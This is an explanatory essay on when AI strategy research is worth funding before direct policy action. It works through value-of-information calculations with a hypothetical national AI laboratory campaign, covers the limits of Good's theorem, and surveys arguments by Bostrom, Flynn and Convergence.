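# The value of information in early AI strategy research: when to clarify the problem before acting

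## What is AI strategy research, and what is it weighed against?

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best handle the transition to a world with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including which goals are worth pursuing. This definition follows one Carrick Flynn gave in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), when he managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He included the political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition. Flynn has since marked the essay as one he no longer endorses, though that probably matters more for its career advice than for its definition.

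The people who do this research mostly want advanced AI to go well, and they could instead work on direct intervention, meaning action intended to change outcomes itself. For example, they could lobby for a law, fund a safety programme or help to negotiate an agreement between states. Time and money spent on research are not available for intervention, so someone has to judge how much the research is worth. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something, compared with making it now.

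### Studying and intervening

Sam Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, placed AI governance work on a spectrum from strategy research to carrying out policy. ("Longtermist" here means motivated by concern for AI's very long-run effects.) One of his examples of strategy research is forecasting when AI will change civilisation on a large scale. If that is close, slowly training a large body of experts looks like a poor plan, and if it is very far off, perhaps other subjects should take priority. Another example is studying whether AI progress will come gradually or in a jump. After a jump, only a few actors would matter much, and most of the value of governance would lie in influencing them. Answering either question affects the world only if someone acts differently because of the answer.

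At the applied end, Clarke mentions two direct interventions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has pressed for a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons, and some organisations commented on the European Union's AI Act, hoping to make the law fit more advanced systems as well as current ones.

Much work falls between research and intervention. Clarke calls planning how to reach an already chosen goal "tactics research". An example is devising practices that would let outsiders check AI companies' claims about their own development work. Jade Leung, commenting on Flynn's draft, pointed out that his scheme had no obvious place for this. Scholarships and fellowships for newcomers fit neither category, since the newcomers may go on to do either. To compare the two, it helps to look at how each produces benefits. Research does so by improving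 a later decision, while intervention is meant to do so without depending on one.

An episode from 1991 shows how large the payoff from research can be. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and two American foundations paid for a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and others wrote a report on who would control the arsenal and presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter had helped to draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. The story opens Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), in which Luke Muehlhauser described the AI governance grants of a large American funder. (His own notes make the report's share of the credit a little uncertain: the senators' staff were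 already working on a similar scheme.)

It was clear without research that stray warheads should be kept from terrorists, and the open questions were about how to do that. But in AI strategy, the goals themselves are often in doubt, which makes the research harder to do and its absence more dangerous.

### Who began the work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and much of the early thinking on AI strategy took place there. In April 2012 Muehlhauser posted *AI risk & opportunity*, a long list of unanswered strategic questions, on the web forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the area in 2015. By 2017 Flynn was recruiting strategy researchers for the Oxford institute, and over the next few years Open Philanthropy funded work by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, first at Yale and then at Oxford. The Centre for the Governance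 of AI also began at the institute and later became independent, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* recounts. The field was small; in January 2022 Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Goals that might be bad

Much of this work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. Authors set the threshold differently. Open Philanthropy defines it as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This test depends on the size of the effect, whatever the system's design. In Muehlhauser's technically modest example, a few narrow programs that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command would meet it if they became the main cause of an accidental large-scale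 war. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, recalls in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 it saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

"Reduce the risk from transformative AI" is too vague an aim to guide day-to-day work, and a single project is hard to judge without some idea of its purpose. An intermediate goal is more specific than that aim but broader than a single project. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* gives comparisons from global health, where "develop cheaper malaria vaccines" would be an intermediate goal. In late 2022 the think tank sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable, and asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals for AI. It received 107 responses.

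People doubt whether malaria vaccines can be made and at what price, but few worry that a cheaper vaccine would do harm. With AI, people do have this kind of worry, which Muehlhauser calls "sign uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by handing the lead to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring economic growth and with it less hostile politics, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards.

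Muehlhauser gives a small calculation to show how much this matters to a funder. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose another grant of the same size has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 40% chance of doing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

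0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and its chance of success is no lower than that of the first. Yet it buys half as much. A funder who likes long shots can put up with many grants that come to nothing, but grants that backfire use up the gains from the others.

A single idea is often enough to show that an action that seemed helpful is harmful. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) called an idea a crucial consideration if accepting it would overturn a large part of one's priorities. He compared discovering one to the experience of a hiker who has a map and compass and is busy with sensible adjustments, such as how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could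 be pointing anywhere, so his care in reading it precisely was wasted.

Computer hardware is a more realistic example. Bostrom tentatively thought slower progress in hardware would be better, though most people would count faster computers as progress. Faster machines would probably bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He did not consider this argument decisive. Someone who expected another technology to wipe out humanity before AI arrived might want AI as soon as possible, and so favor faster hardware.

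### Strategic clarity

Strategic clarity is knowing well enough which goals and actions would help to commit resources to them. It comes in degrees, and a funder can have enough of it for one grant and too little for another. Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, introduced a sequence of essays on why the field had so little. The sequence breaks strategic clarity into components:

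- a detailed account of the problem's strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine what sort of problem it is;
- an understanding of the available options, meaning the people, institutions and policy tools that could contribute to a solution;
- a theory of victory, which is a story of how the world gets through the transition safely, and which makes it possible to rank the options.

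Most of the research has gone into the parameters. In a later literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, Maas sorts them into technical parameters (how AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe), deployment parameters (who will build it and what they will do with it) and governance parameters (when and how anyone could usefully step in). He calls research on them problem-clarifying, and distinguishes it from research that maps the options and work that recommends policies. The components depend on each other. A list of policy tools is of little use without knowing what the tools should achieve, and a theory of victory that assumes twenty years of preparation fails if there are only five.

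People can have strategic clarity without agreeing. Two groups might each hold a worked-out view and pursue different plans, and this could even be healthy if neither wrecks the other's work. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that Open Philanthropy did not need expert consensus before spending large sums on a goal, but he still took the lack of consensus as a sign that the field lacked strategic clarity. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he reported very little agreement on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely.

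### What makes a field immature

A field is immature when its members lack agreed questions, concepts and methods as well as results. Researchers testing a malaria vaccine, by contrast, lack only the result. They know what question they are asking, share a definition of infection, and know how to run a trial and what result would count as success.

Early AI strategy research fits that description on each count. Researchers did not share a vocabulary. Maas's review lists a dozen terms for advanced AI that are not synonyms, including "strong AI", "human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Researchers also did not share a list of questions. When Flynn listed the topics he thought most needed study, such as arms races and the openness of research, one reader of his draft replied that it was not a good sample of the important ones.

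The methods were in the worst state. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for turning vague, connected questions into ones that others can study. He thought the field needed this more than anything else, but admitted that he had tried it and failed, and that he did not know how people who were good at it did it. He advised beginners to read around the area, find a topic and "do magic".

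Ben Garfinkel, another of Flynn's commenters, gave an example of a question that needs this treatment: how could AI plausibly develop, and how do the policy implications differ between scenarios? With a good classification of scenarios, a researcher could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C, and someone else could check the claim. Without one, two people who disagree about the policy may be imagining different futures without being able to tell.

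### The case of a national laboratory

In 2017, Flynn considered several policy questions unsettled, including whether a national AI laboratory was desirable. Suppose a small advocacy group has money for one project over the next three years and is considering a campaign for the government to found one.

The laboratory might help, because a public institution need not please shareholders and could hold back a system that seemed unsafe. It might also do harm if rival governments took it for the start of a race and founded their own laboratories. Flynn printed a comment by Miles Brundage, another researcher who had read his draft, on a related proposal for international research projects in neutral countries. Brundage warned that big new projects might create more opportunities for information to leak and might politicise the subject. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers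 who open themselves to inspection. If that is the better policy, a successful campaign for the laboratory could do harm by using up the money and political attention needed for the subsidies.

The answer depends on which strategic perspective is right, so the group will not find it by asking around. Maas's sequence distinguishes fifteen such perspectives, including one left blank for any he had not thought of. Someone with the "Partisan" view, who wants to pick a champion and help it develop transformative AI first, could well favour a national laboratory. A "Coalitional" thinker wants a joint programme that averts races, and would probably see a purely national one as counterproductive. A "Containing" thinker, who wants transformative AI delayed or never built, would like it even less. Someone with the "Exploratory" view would say that the group knows too little to act safely and should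 fund research.

The group could instead commission a study. Historians could examine how earlier state laboratories affected the behaviour of rival states, and interviewers could ask foreign officials how they would respond to this one. If the findings were bad, the group would avoid doing harm. There is a strong reason to check first because such decisions are hard to reverse. As Flynn observed, it is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law that was recently lobbied for and passed, and easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

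The same stickiness makes it risky to wait. One reader replied to Flynn that governments would make AI policy whether or not the strategists had finished thinking, noting that China had published a national AI strategy only months before. Another guessed that in some areas the time left for effective action might be between one and five years. An action's window is the period in which it can still affect the outcome, and the advocacy group does not know how long its own window will last. If the legislature settles the matter after two years, a three-year study of the laboratory is worth nothing to that decision, while a rougher six-month study might have been worth a great deal.

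## How is the value of information calculated?

The advocacy group deciding whether to campaign for a national AI laboratory could put numbers on its choice. Suppose the policy is worth +100 if rival governments carry on as before (the favourable case) and −80 if they start a race (the unfavourable case). Doing nothing is worth 0 in either case. The units are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the values matter. The group thinks the favourable case has a probability of 0.6.

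### A worked example

If the group acts now, it expects

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−80) = 28,

so if it had to decide today it should go ahead. Now imagine that someone could tell it for certain which world it is in. There is a 0.6 chance that the answer is "favourable", in which case the group acts and gets 100, and a 0.4 chance that it is "unfavourable", in which case the group stays at home and gets 0. Before hearing the answer it therefore expects 60. The difference, 60 − 28 = 32, is the expected value of perfect information.

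The same 32 can be calculated another way. The group was going to act anyway, so good news would not change its decision. All of the gain comes from the 0.4 chance that the answer prevents a mistake that would lose 80, and 0.4 × 80 = 32.

Real studies make errors, so suppose the group can commission one that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever world it is in. The calculation takes each possible result in turn:

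- The study reports "favourable" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a favourable world then rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. Acting is now worth about 74, so the group acts.
- The study reports "unfavourable" with probability 0.44. The probability of a favourable world falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. Acting is now worth about −31, so the group does nothing and gets 0.

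Weighting the two by their probabilities gives 41.6. This is 13.6 more than the expected value of acting now, and that difference is the expected value of sample information. A study that is right four times in five is thus worth less than half as much as certainty. It prevents a harmful campaign with probability 0.32, which adds 25.6 to the expected value, but its mistakes also lead the group to drop a good campaign with probability 0.12, which subtracts 12.

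Now suppose the group starts out more confident, with a probability of 0.95 that the world is favourable. Acting now is worth 91. If the result of the same study is "unfavourable", the probability falls only to about 0.83, and acting is still worth about 69. The group would act whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing. Perfect information would still be worth 4, since it would avoid a 0.05 chance of losing 80, but a study would have to be right about 96% of the time before an unfavourable result could change the group's decision.

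### The general formulas

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) gave these quantities their standard definitions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a mathematical book for readers trained in statistics about decisions that can wait for more data. In one example, a factory can send a batch of parts straight to assembly or pay to inspect every piece. They thought that statisticians who skipped this sort of analysis made essentially arbitrary decisions, and that these statisticians regarded the conventional 5% and 95% thresholds with a "superstitious awe" like the one many people feel about the number 13.

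In slightly simplified notation, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here s is a state of the world, such as "rivals start a race", P(s) is its probability, a is an available action, and u(a, s) is how good the outcome is if the decision-maker takes action a in state s. Σₛ means "add up over all states", and maxₐ means "take the best action". The two halves of the formula differ only in the order of these operations. In the first half, the decision-maker learns the state before picking the best action, whereas in the second half they must pick one action without knowing the state.

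For a study that can be wrong, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

EVSI = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) · u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here r is a result the study might give, P(r) is the probability of that result, and P(s | r) is the probability of state s once the result is known. The formula extends the calculation in the two bullet points above to any number of results. Subtracting the cost of the study gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. If the study costs the equivalent of 5 units, the group gains 8.6 by commissioning it. If it costs 20, the group should act without it.

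The subtraction requires costs and benefits to be on the same scale. Money is the obvious choice, but patients cured or hours of research can also work if each additional unit is worth about the same as the last.

EVPI is a sensible place to start because it is much easier to compute than EVSI and needs no assumptions about how a study might err. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as an upper bound on the value of any survey or investigation meant to supply the information. The advocacy group can therefore reject a study costing 40, more than the EVPI of 32, without asking how good the study is. The bound also tightens as evidence comes in. After the 80% study, the remaining perfect information is worth 32 − 13.6 = 18.4 in expectation, so no follow-up study can be worth more than this on average.

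In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard illustrated the idea by asking what one should pay a clairvoyant. His example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Suppose its cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is, independently, equally likely to be anything from zero to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost exactly before bidding would raise the expected profit by only about $10,000, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it.

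So two things can both be very uncertain but differ enormously in how much they are worth learning. Learning both the company's own cost and the bid it has to beat would add about $302,000, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Once the company knows the bid it has to beat, it can use its own cost to decide whether the job is worth winning at that price. Someone who values research questions one at a time can miss this sort of gain.

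### What makes information valuable

The table applies the formulas to the same policy for different starting probabilities. In each case the study is right 80% of the time.

| Probability that the world is favourable | Value of acting now | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect information | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −62 | Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −26 | Do nothing | 30 | 12.8 |
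| 0.44 | 0 | Either | 44.4 | 26.7 |
| 0.60 | 28 | Act | 32 | 13.6 |
| 0.80 | 64 | Act | 16 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 91 | Act | 4 | 0 |

Information is worth most when acting and doing nothing look equally good, which with these payoffs is at a probability of 80/180, or about 0.44. Its value falls on either side of that point. The imperfect study is worth nothing below about 0.17, where the group would not act even after a favourable report, or above about 0.76, where it would act even after an unfavourable one.

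The value of the study therefore depends heavily on the starting probability. Two members of the group who put it at 0.6 and 0.8 agree that the policy is a good idea, but one should be willing to pay up to 13.6 for the study and the other should pay nothing. Raiffa and Schlaifer observed that once a lot of data is in, people with different starting views often end up close enough that their differences don't matter. But the decision whether to collect any data "must always depend critically on the prior distribution", meaning the probabilities someone holds beforehand. They concluded that decision-makers have to state their best judgement, even if they wish they had more evidence for it.

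The study's value also depends on how much the group would lose by making the wrong choice and how likely it is to make that choice without the study, so even a very important policy may not be worth studying further. Multiplying both payoffs by ten makes the study worth ten times as much. But if only the upside rises, from +100 to +1,000, the study becomes worthless at a probability of 0.6, because the group would now go ahead even after an unfavourable report.

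A study has value only if its accuracy passes a threshold. At a starting probability of 0.6, a study that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing, one that is right 70% of the time is worth 4.4, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 22.8. So a cheap, low-quality study can be a complete waste, even though it shifts the probabilities a little.

The group also has to be free to act on what it learns. If it has already promised its donors a campaign, and cancelling after an unfavourable report would cost it 30, the study's value drops from 13.6 to 0.4. (How far an action can be undone, and what it costs to wait, matter enough to need separate treatment.)

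Real policies rarely have only two possible payoffs, but the calculation changes little if they have many. When a group is choosing between acting and doing nothing, and currently leans towards acting, EVPI is the average loss that perfect information would let it avoid, counting every case without a loss as zero. Suppose the policy's value follows a bell curve with the same average as before, 28, and the same standard deviation, about 88. Perfect information is then worth about 23, but only about 7 if the standard deviation is half as large. Information is valuable when uncertainty is wide and includes a substantial chance of harm, as with the sign uncertainty that Muehlhauser described in AI governance.

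### Good's theorem

In all of these examples, the study's value was either positive or zero. In a 1967 note, the British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less.

The proof is short. Let b be the action that looks best now. Whatever result the study gives, b is still available afterwards, so for every result r,

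maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | r) · u(b, s)

We then average both sides over the possible results, using their probabilities P(r). The left side becomes the expected value of deciding after the study. The right side becomes the expected value of doing b now, because the updated probabilities average back to the original ones: P(s) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(s | r). Deciding later is therefore at least as good. *Sequential Decisions* gives a stronger result, that postponing is strictly better if the study's result might change the decision.

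Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved before Good did that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, but his proof was published only decades later, as Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Wheeler reports that Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence, have made the result part of their lore, which holds that any apparent exception must involve knowledge that only seemed free.

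The proof assumes that the decision-maker chooses whatever has the highest expected value and updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. Good also assumed that the evidence is learned with certainty, but Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (online 2022), extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a document glimpsed in poor light.

"Free" is a strong condition as well. Making the observation must take no money or time, cause no distress, and not affect anything that the success of the action depends on. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without its presuppositions. For example, suppose the advocacy group learns about rival governments by interviewing their officials, and the interviews alert them to the plan. If this lowers the probability of a favourable world from 0.6 to 0.45, the expected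 value of doing the study and then deciding is only 27.2, slightly less than that of acting at once.

People also have to respond sensibly to what they learn. Suppose an unfavourable report makes the confident group, which starts with a probability of 0.95, panic and abandon the campaign, although the campaign is still a good bet. The group's expected value falls from 91 to 75.2. The report does no harm by itself, but a group that knows it would panic has a reason not to read it.

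### Caution and vague probabilities

The theorem can also fail for people who follow their own decision rule perfectly, if that rule gives bad outcomes extra weight just because they are worse than the others. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended a rule of this kind, and argued in 2010 that people who follow it can rationally turn down free evidence. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't create an exception. If a second million dollars would do less good than the first, a funder can include that in the values u(a, s), and the theorem still holds.

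A simple version starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. For the confident group, acting now scores

−80 + 0.95² × 180 ≈ 82.

Suppose this group is offered a free study that is right 92% of the time. There is about a 12% chance of an unfavourable report, which would lower the probability of a favourable world to 0.62. Acting would then score about −10, so the group would pull out. The group can foresee this before the study. The plan of taking the study and then following its own rule scores only about 76, because the study would stop a good campaign more often than a bad one, so the group prefers to decline the study. A group that maximised expected value would go ahead whatever the result, and would lose nothing by reading the report.

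I doubt this should worry strategy researchers much. It affects people who are already fairly confident and fear being talked out of a good plan, whereas people usually complain that nobody has good grounds for confidence about AI strategy. At the original probability of 0.6, the group would not campaign without more information under the same cautious rule, and the 80% study raises its score from 0 to about 11.

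Vague probabilities are harder to dismiss. Many people would give a range rather than a single number for the chance that rivals start a race. In 2008, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld described cases in which people with such imprecise beliefs would pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories.

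Information can turn a precise belief into a very vague one. Suppose the group again puts the probability of a favourable world at exactly 0.6, and a foreign official offers to tell it, for free, which world it is in. He is either honest or under orders to say the opposite of the truth. The group knows only that the chance he is honest is between 10% and 90%, and is the same in both worlds. If he says "favourable", the probability of a favourable world could be anywhere from 0.14 (if he is probably lying) to 0.93 (if he is probably honest). If he says "unfavourable", the range is the same.

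Suppose the group judges each action by the worst expected value in its range, which is a natural way to be cautious. Acting now scores 28. After the group hears the official, whatever he says, acting scores about −54, so the group does nothing. Because the group can predict this, it should be willing to give up as much as 28 in expected value to avoid the conversation. A group that put the probability of his being honest at exactly 50% would ignore him.

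It would also help if the group could decide beforehand to stick to its plan whatever he said, and trust itself to do so. Bradley and Steele acknowledge that their result depends on a disputable view of how people should handle a sequence of decisions. Still, the example is plausible for AI strategy, where much of the evidence comes from companies and governments with reasons to mislead, and published estimates are often vague. Open Philanthropy's estimate of "at least 10%" for transformative AI, for example, set only a lower limit. It is probably best to decide how much weight a source deserves before hearing from it.

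### When the list is incomplete

Every formula so far begins with a list. Raiffa and Schlaifer require the decision-maker to write down the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the available experiments and their possible results, then assign values and probabilities. They did not think mathematics could supply this list. They wrote that the first step is "a purely intuitive selection" of the actions that seem worth considering, and that formal methods can help to choose among them only after that. They also conceded that informal thinking sometimes narrows the choice to one action, which leaves nothing to calculate.

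AI strategists often lack a decent list of possible actions, unlike a factory manager deciding whether to inspect a batch of parts. The advocacy group listed only two, campaigning for the laboratory and doing nothing. Suppose its research turns up a third, subsidising existing developers, and it works out that this would be worth 70 in either world. Its expected value rises from 28 to 70, a gain of 42, which is more than the 32 that was supposed to be the most any study could be worth. The arithmetic is correct, but the limit of 32 applied only to learning which of the listed states was true, and the group found a new action instead.

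New states of the world can matter as much as new actions. Say someone points out a possibility that the group had overlooked, with a probability of 10%, in which the laboratory's research leaks and the policy is worth −500. If the old possibilities keep their relative odds, the expected value of the campaign is now

0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × (−500) = −24.8,

and the group should drop it. This is one of Bostrom's crucial considerations in miniature. No calculation with the original two states could have put a value on finding it, because a possibility that nobody has thought of has no probability in the formula.

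Exploratory research can also be worth less than the formulas say, because Good's guarantee fails along with the ceiling. His proof requires the updated probabilities to average back to the original ones, and they can't do this for a possibility that was missing from the original list. Suppose there is also a cheap security measure that would prevent the leak entirely, and nobody has thought of that either. A group that discovers the danger but not the remedy will abandon a policy that would have been worth 28 with the remedy in place, and will end up worse off even though what it learned was true.

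In a field where people can't yet list their options, this failure matters far more than the other two. A funder can get around excessive caution by choosing a different decision rule, and can often deal with a vague source by deciding in advance how much to trust it, but neither remedy produces a missing option. The funder could add a line for "something we haven't thought of", but its probability and payoff would be guesses, and those guesses might well dominate the result.

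The formulas are useful for narrower choices. If the group has settled on two or three serious options and wants to know whether to pay for interviews about rivals' reactions, it can calculate a ceiling on what that information is worth and reject studies that cost more. It shouldn't use that ceiling to decide how much to spend on looking for better options.

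## Why might an immature field gain most from clarifying its problem?

The formulas set no limit on what a search for better options might be worth, but they also give no reason to expect it to succeed. Advocates of funding AI strategy research have therefore had to argue for it in other ways. Bostrom began with the point that often nobody knows whether a change would help or harm. Flynn thought many capable researchers were stuck because they lacked a clear question. The organisation Convergence based its argument on how research fields grow. All three recommended more research, though Bostrom and Flynn disagreed about how much a little extra effort would achieve.

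### When nobody knows which direction is better

Bostrom made his case in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 29* (2015). The argument starts from the claim that a discovery benefits people only by giving them information sooner than they would otherwise have had it. If a mathematician solves a famous problem that someone else would have solved five years later, and nobody has a use for the solution in the meantime, the work has done little good, however brilliant it was. Bostrom therefore wanted people to concentrate on questions that need answers before superintelligence arrives, and to leave timeless questions to later and probably more capable minds.

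Bostrom also wanted the work to help in a wide range of scenarios, and a little extra effort to make a noticeable difference. World peace would be good in almost any scenario, but so many people already pursue it that a few more would make little difference. Some technical AI research might do harm by speeding up the development of powerful systems more than the development of ways to control them. Bostrom thought two aims met all his requirements: strategic analysis, by which he meant a search for crucial considerations, and capacity building, or gathering people and donors who could act on the findings. He was fairly confident that more insight and more capacity would be good, but for many of the other things people might try to change, he wrote, "we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

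A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose a safe policy will be worth either 20 or 220, with equal chances, and a risky one either −100 or +100. The gap between the good and bad outcomes is 200 in both cases. If the only alternative is to do nothing, perfect information about the safe policy is worth nothing, because anyone would adopt it either way. For the risky policy it is worth 50, since half the time it prevents a loss of 100. So uncertainty about whether a policy will do any good matters much more than uncertainty about how much good it will do.

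But this calculation only measures what an answer would be worth to someone who had it. Bostrom's 2014 talk on crucial considerations gives some grounds for doubting that a search would end in an answer. He described "deliberation ladders", sequences of considerations in which each one reverses the advice of the last, and gave the public funding of nanotechnology as an example:

- Governments should fund it, for the sake of medicine and clean energy.
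- They should not, because it could lead to new weapons of mass destruction.
- They should, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people had better get there first.
- They should not add money, because the responsible people are already ahead, and going faster leaves less time to prepare.
- They should add money at once, because nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish.
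- They should not, because it would be better for superintelligence to come first. It could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove the dangers of superintelligence.
- People with this worry should nevertheless avoid opposing the funding, because they would alienate the scientists whose help they need.

By this point the advice has changed direction six times, and Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the ladder stopped there.

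The value of a partial search depends on how the considerations combine. Suppose ten considerations bear on a decision, and each is equally likely to reverse the verdict or leave it alone. Someone who has found nine still has an even chance of being wrong, so the nine are no help without the tenth. Now suppose instead that each is a separate point for or against the policy, and that all have the same weight. Then nine of them practically decide the matter, because the tenth can at most produce a tie. Some steps of Bostrom's ladder belong to this second case, although the ladder looks like the first. The military uses of nanotechnology, for example, don't cancel its medical benefits. A funder who roughly estimated the size of each of the seven considerations would probably do better than one who followed whichever came last.

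One reader in Grace's group questioned Bostrom's preference for work that helps in many scenarios. A project can be good in expectation without being good in most cases, so the preference sounded to the reader like just a dislike of ambiguity. The reader agreed the preference would make sense if people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms. That seems likely enough among people who want to save the world, but Bostrom hadn't argued for it.

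### Making questions that other people can take up

Flynn's argument, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, has less to do with what research reveals than with who can work on it. In 2017 AI strategy had few clear questions to offer, so most of the economists, lawyers and specialists in Chinese politics who might have helped had nowhere to start. Disentanglement research would give them something to do. Their results should in time lead to concrete policy recommendations, and then the people who carry out policy could get to work as well. Flynn thought that progress on the disentangling might create jobs for dozens or hundreds of others. (He also concluded that most policy work should wait in the meantime, which is a separate claim.)

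Several of Flynn's readers complained that this sort of research is hard to picture without examples. Leung suggested that a finished piece might model one part of AI strategy, setting out its components and the links between them, or might divide a future scenario into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every case. Someone else in the discussion named Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear security and Ronald Coase's in economics as precedents. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) probably comes close to what Flynn had in mind. The question of how governments should handle superintelligence is too big for anyone to take up. The paper lists the features that would make the situation unusual and derives from them considerations that policymakers should give extra weight. A lawyer or an economist could then study one of these considerations without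 first forming a view of the whole.

The multiplier could be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person spends two years trying to disentangle a question, with a 5% chance of success. Success would let 30 researchers each do one more unit of useful work a year for five years, or 150 units in all, so the attempt is worth 7.5 units in expectation. If the same person could have produced 2 units by working on something well defined, the attempt is nearly four times as valuable.

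The result depends heavily on how many researchers are waiting for the question and how soon someone else would have cleared it up. If only three researchers are waiting, success yields 15 units and the attempt is worth 0.75, so the person should have done the ordinary work. The same is true if someone else would have cleared up the question a year later, because the gain is then one year of work by 30 people, and 5% of that is 1.5 units. Bostrom's point that a discovery is valuable because it arrives earlier than it otherwise would applies to disentangling a question as much as to proving a theorem.

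Flynn's reviewers disagreed about how many people were stuck. In a note, Flynn wrote that they mainly disputed how many concrete, well-defined questions were still open and how much answering them would achieve. If there were many, new researchers could have started on those, with little need for a disentangler.

One commenter doubted the value of conceptual analysis, at least for understanding how large organisations behave. If ten clever outsiders divided the medical establishment into neat hypotheses, the commenter said, someone with years of experience in medicine could refute the result in minutes. AI strategy depends a good deal on governments and companies, which are just as hard to understand from outside, so experience of working in them might clarify more than conceptual analysis would. The objection is weaker for questions about systems that don't exist yet, since nobody has experience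 of those.

The supply of people who can do this work is also a problem. Flynn had watched people he considered much smarter than himself struggle with disentanglement, and the only way he knew to identify talent for it was a record of having done it before. That fits badly with Bostrom's confidence that a small extra investment in analysis could make a relatively large difference. If Flynn was right, a funder who doubles the budget may get twice as many attempts and no more successes. The multiplier might still justify funding those attempts, but the funder would be betting on a few unusual people.

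### Levels of research and the S-curve

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson put these ideas into a more general model in *A case for strategy research* (2019). They wrote about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, and treated AI strategy as one part of that subject. Their post also served to justify founding Convergence, which does strategy research, so they had a stake in the conclusion.

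They arranged research in levels by how directly it guides action. Values research is about what is worth wanting. Strategy research is about how best to achieve a high-level goal, for example how to divide money between existential risks. Tactics research is about how to carry out one part of the resulting plan. If the plan includes making competition over AI less dangerous, one tactical question is how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments. Each level builds on the one above it. People who skip strategy research still follow a strategy, but it is unspoken and usually crude, such as "if something is important, persuade influential people of it".

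On this view, strategy research is most valuable when a community already knows roughly what it wants, does not expect to change its mind much about that, and lacks strategic clarity. Rozendal and colleagues thought that people working on existential risk were in this position, with a goal but only a basic understanding of who the important actors were, what those actors could do and which plans were best.

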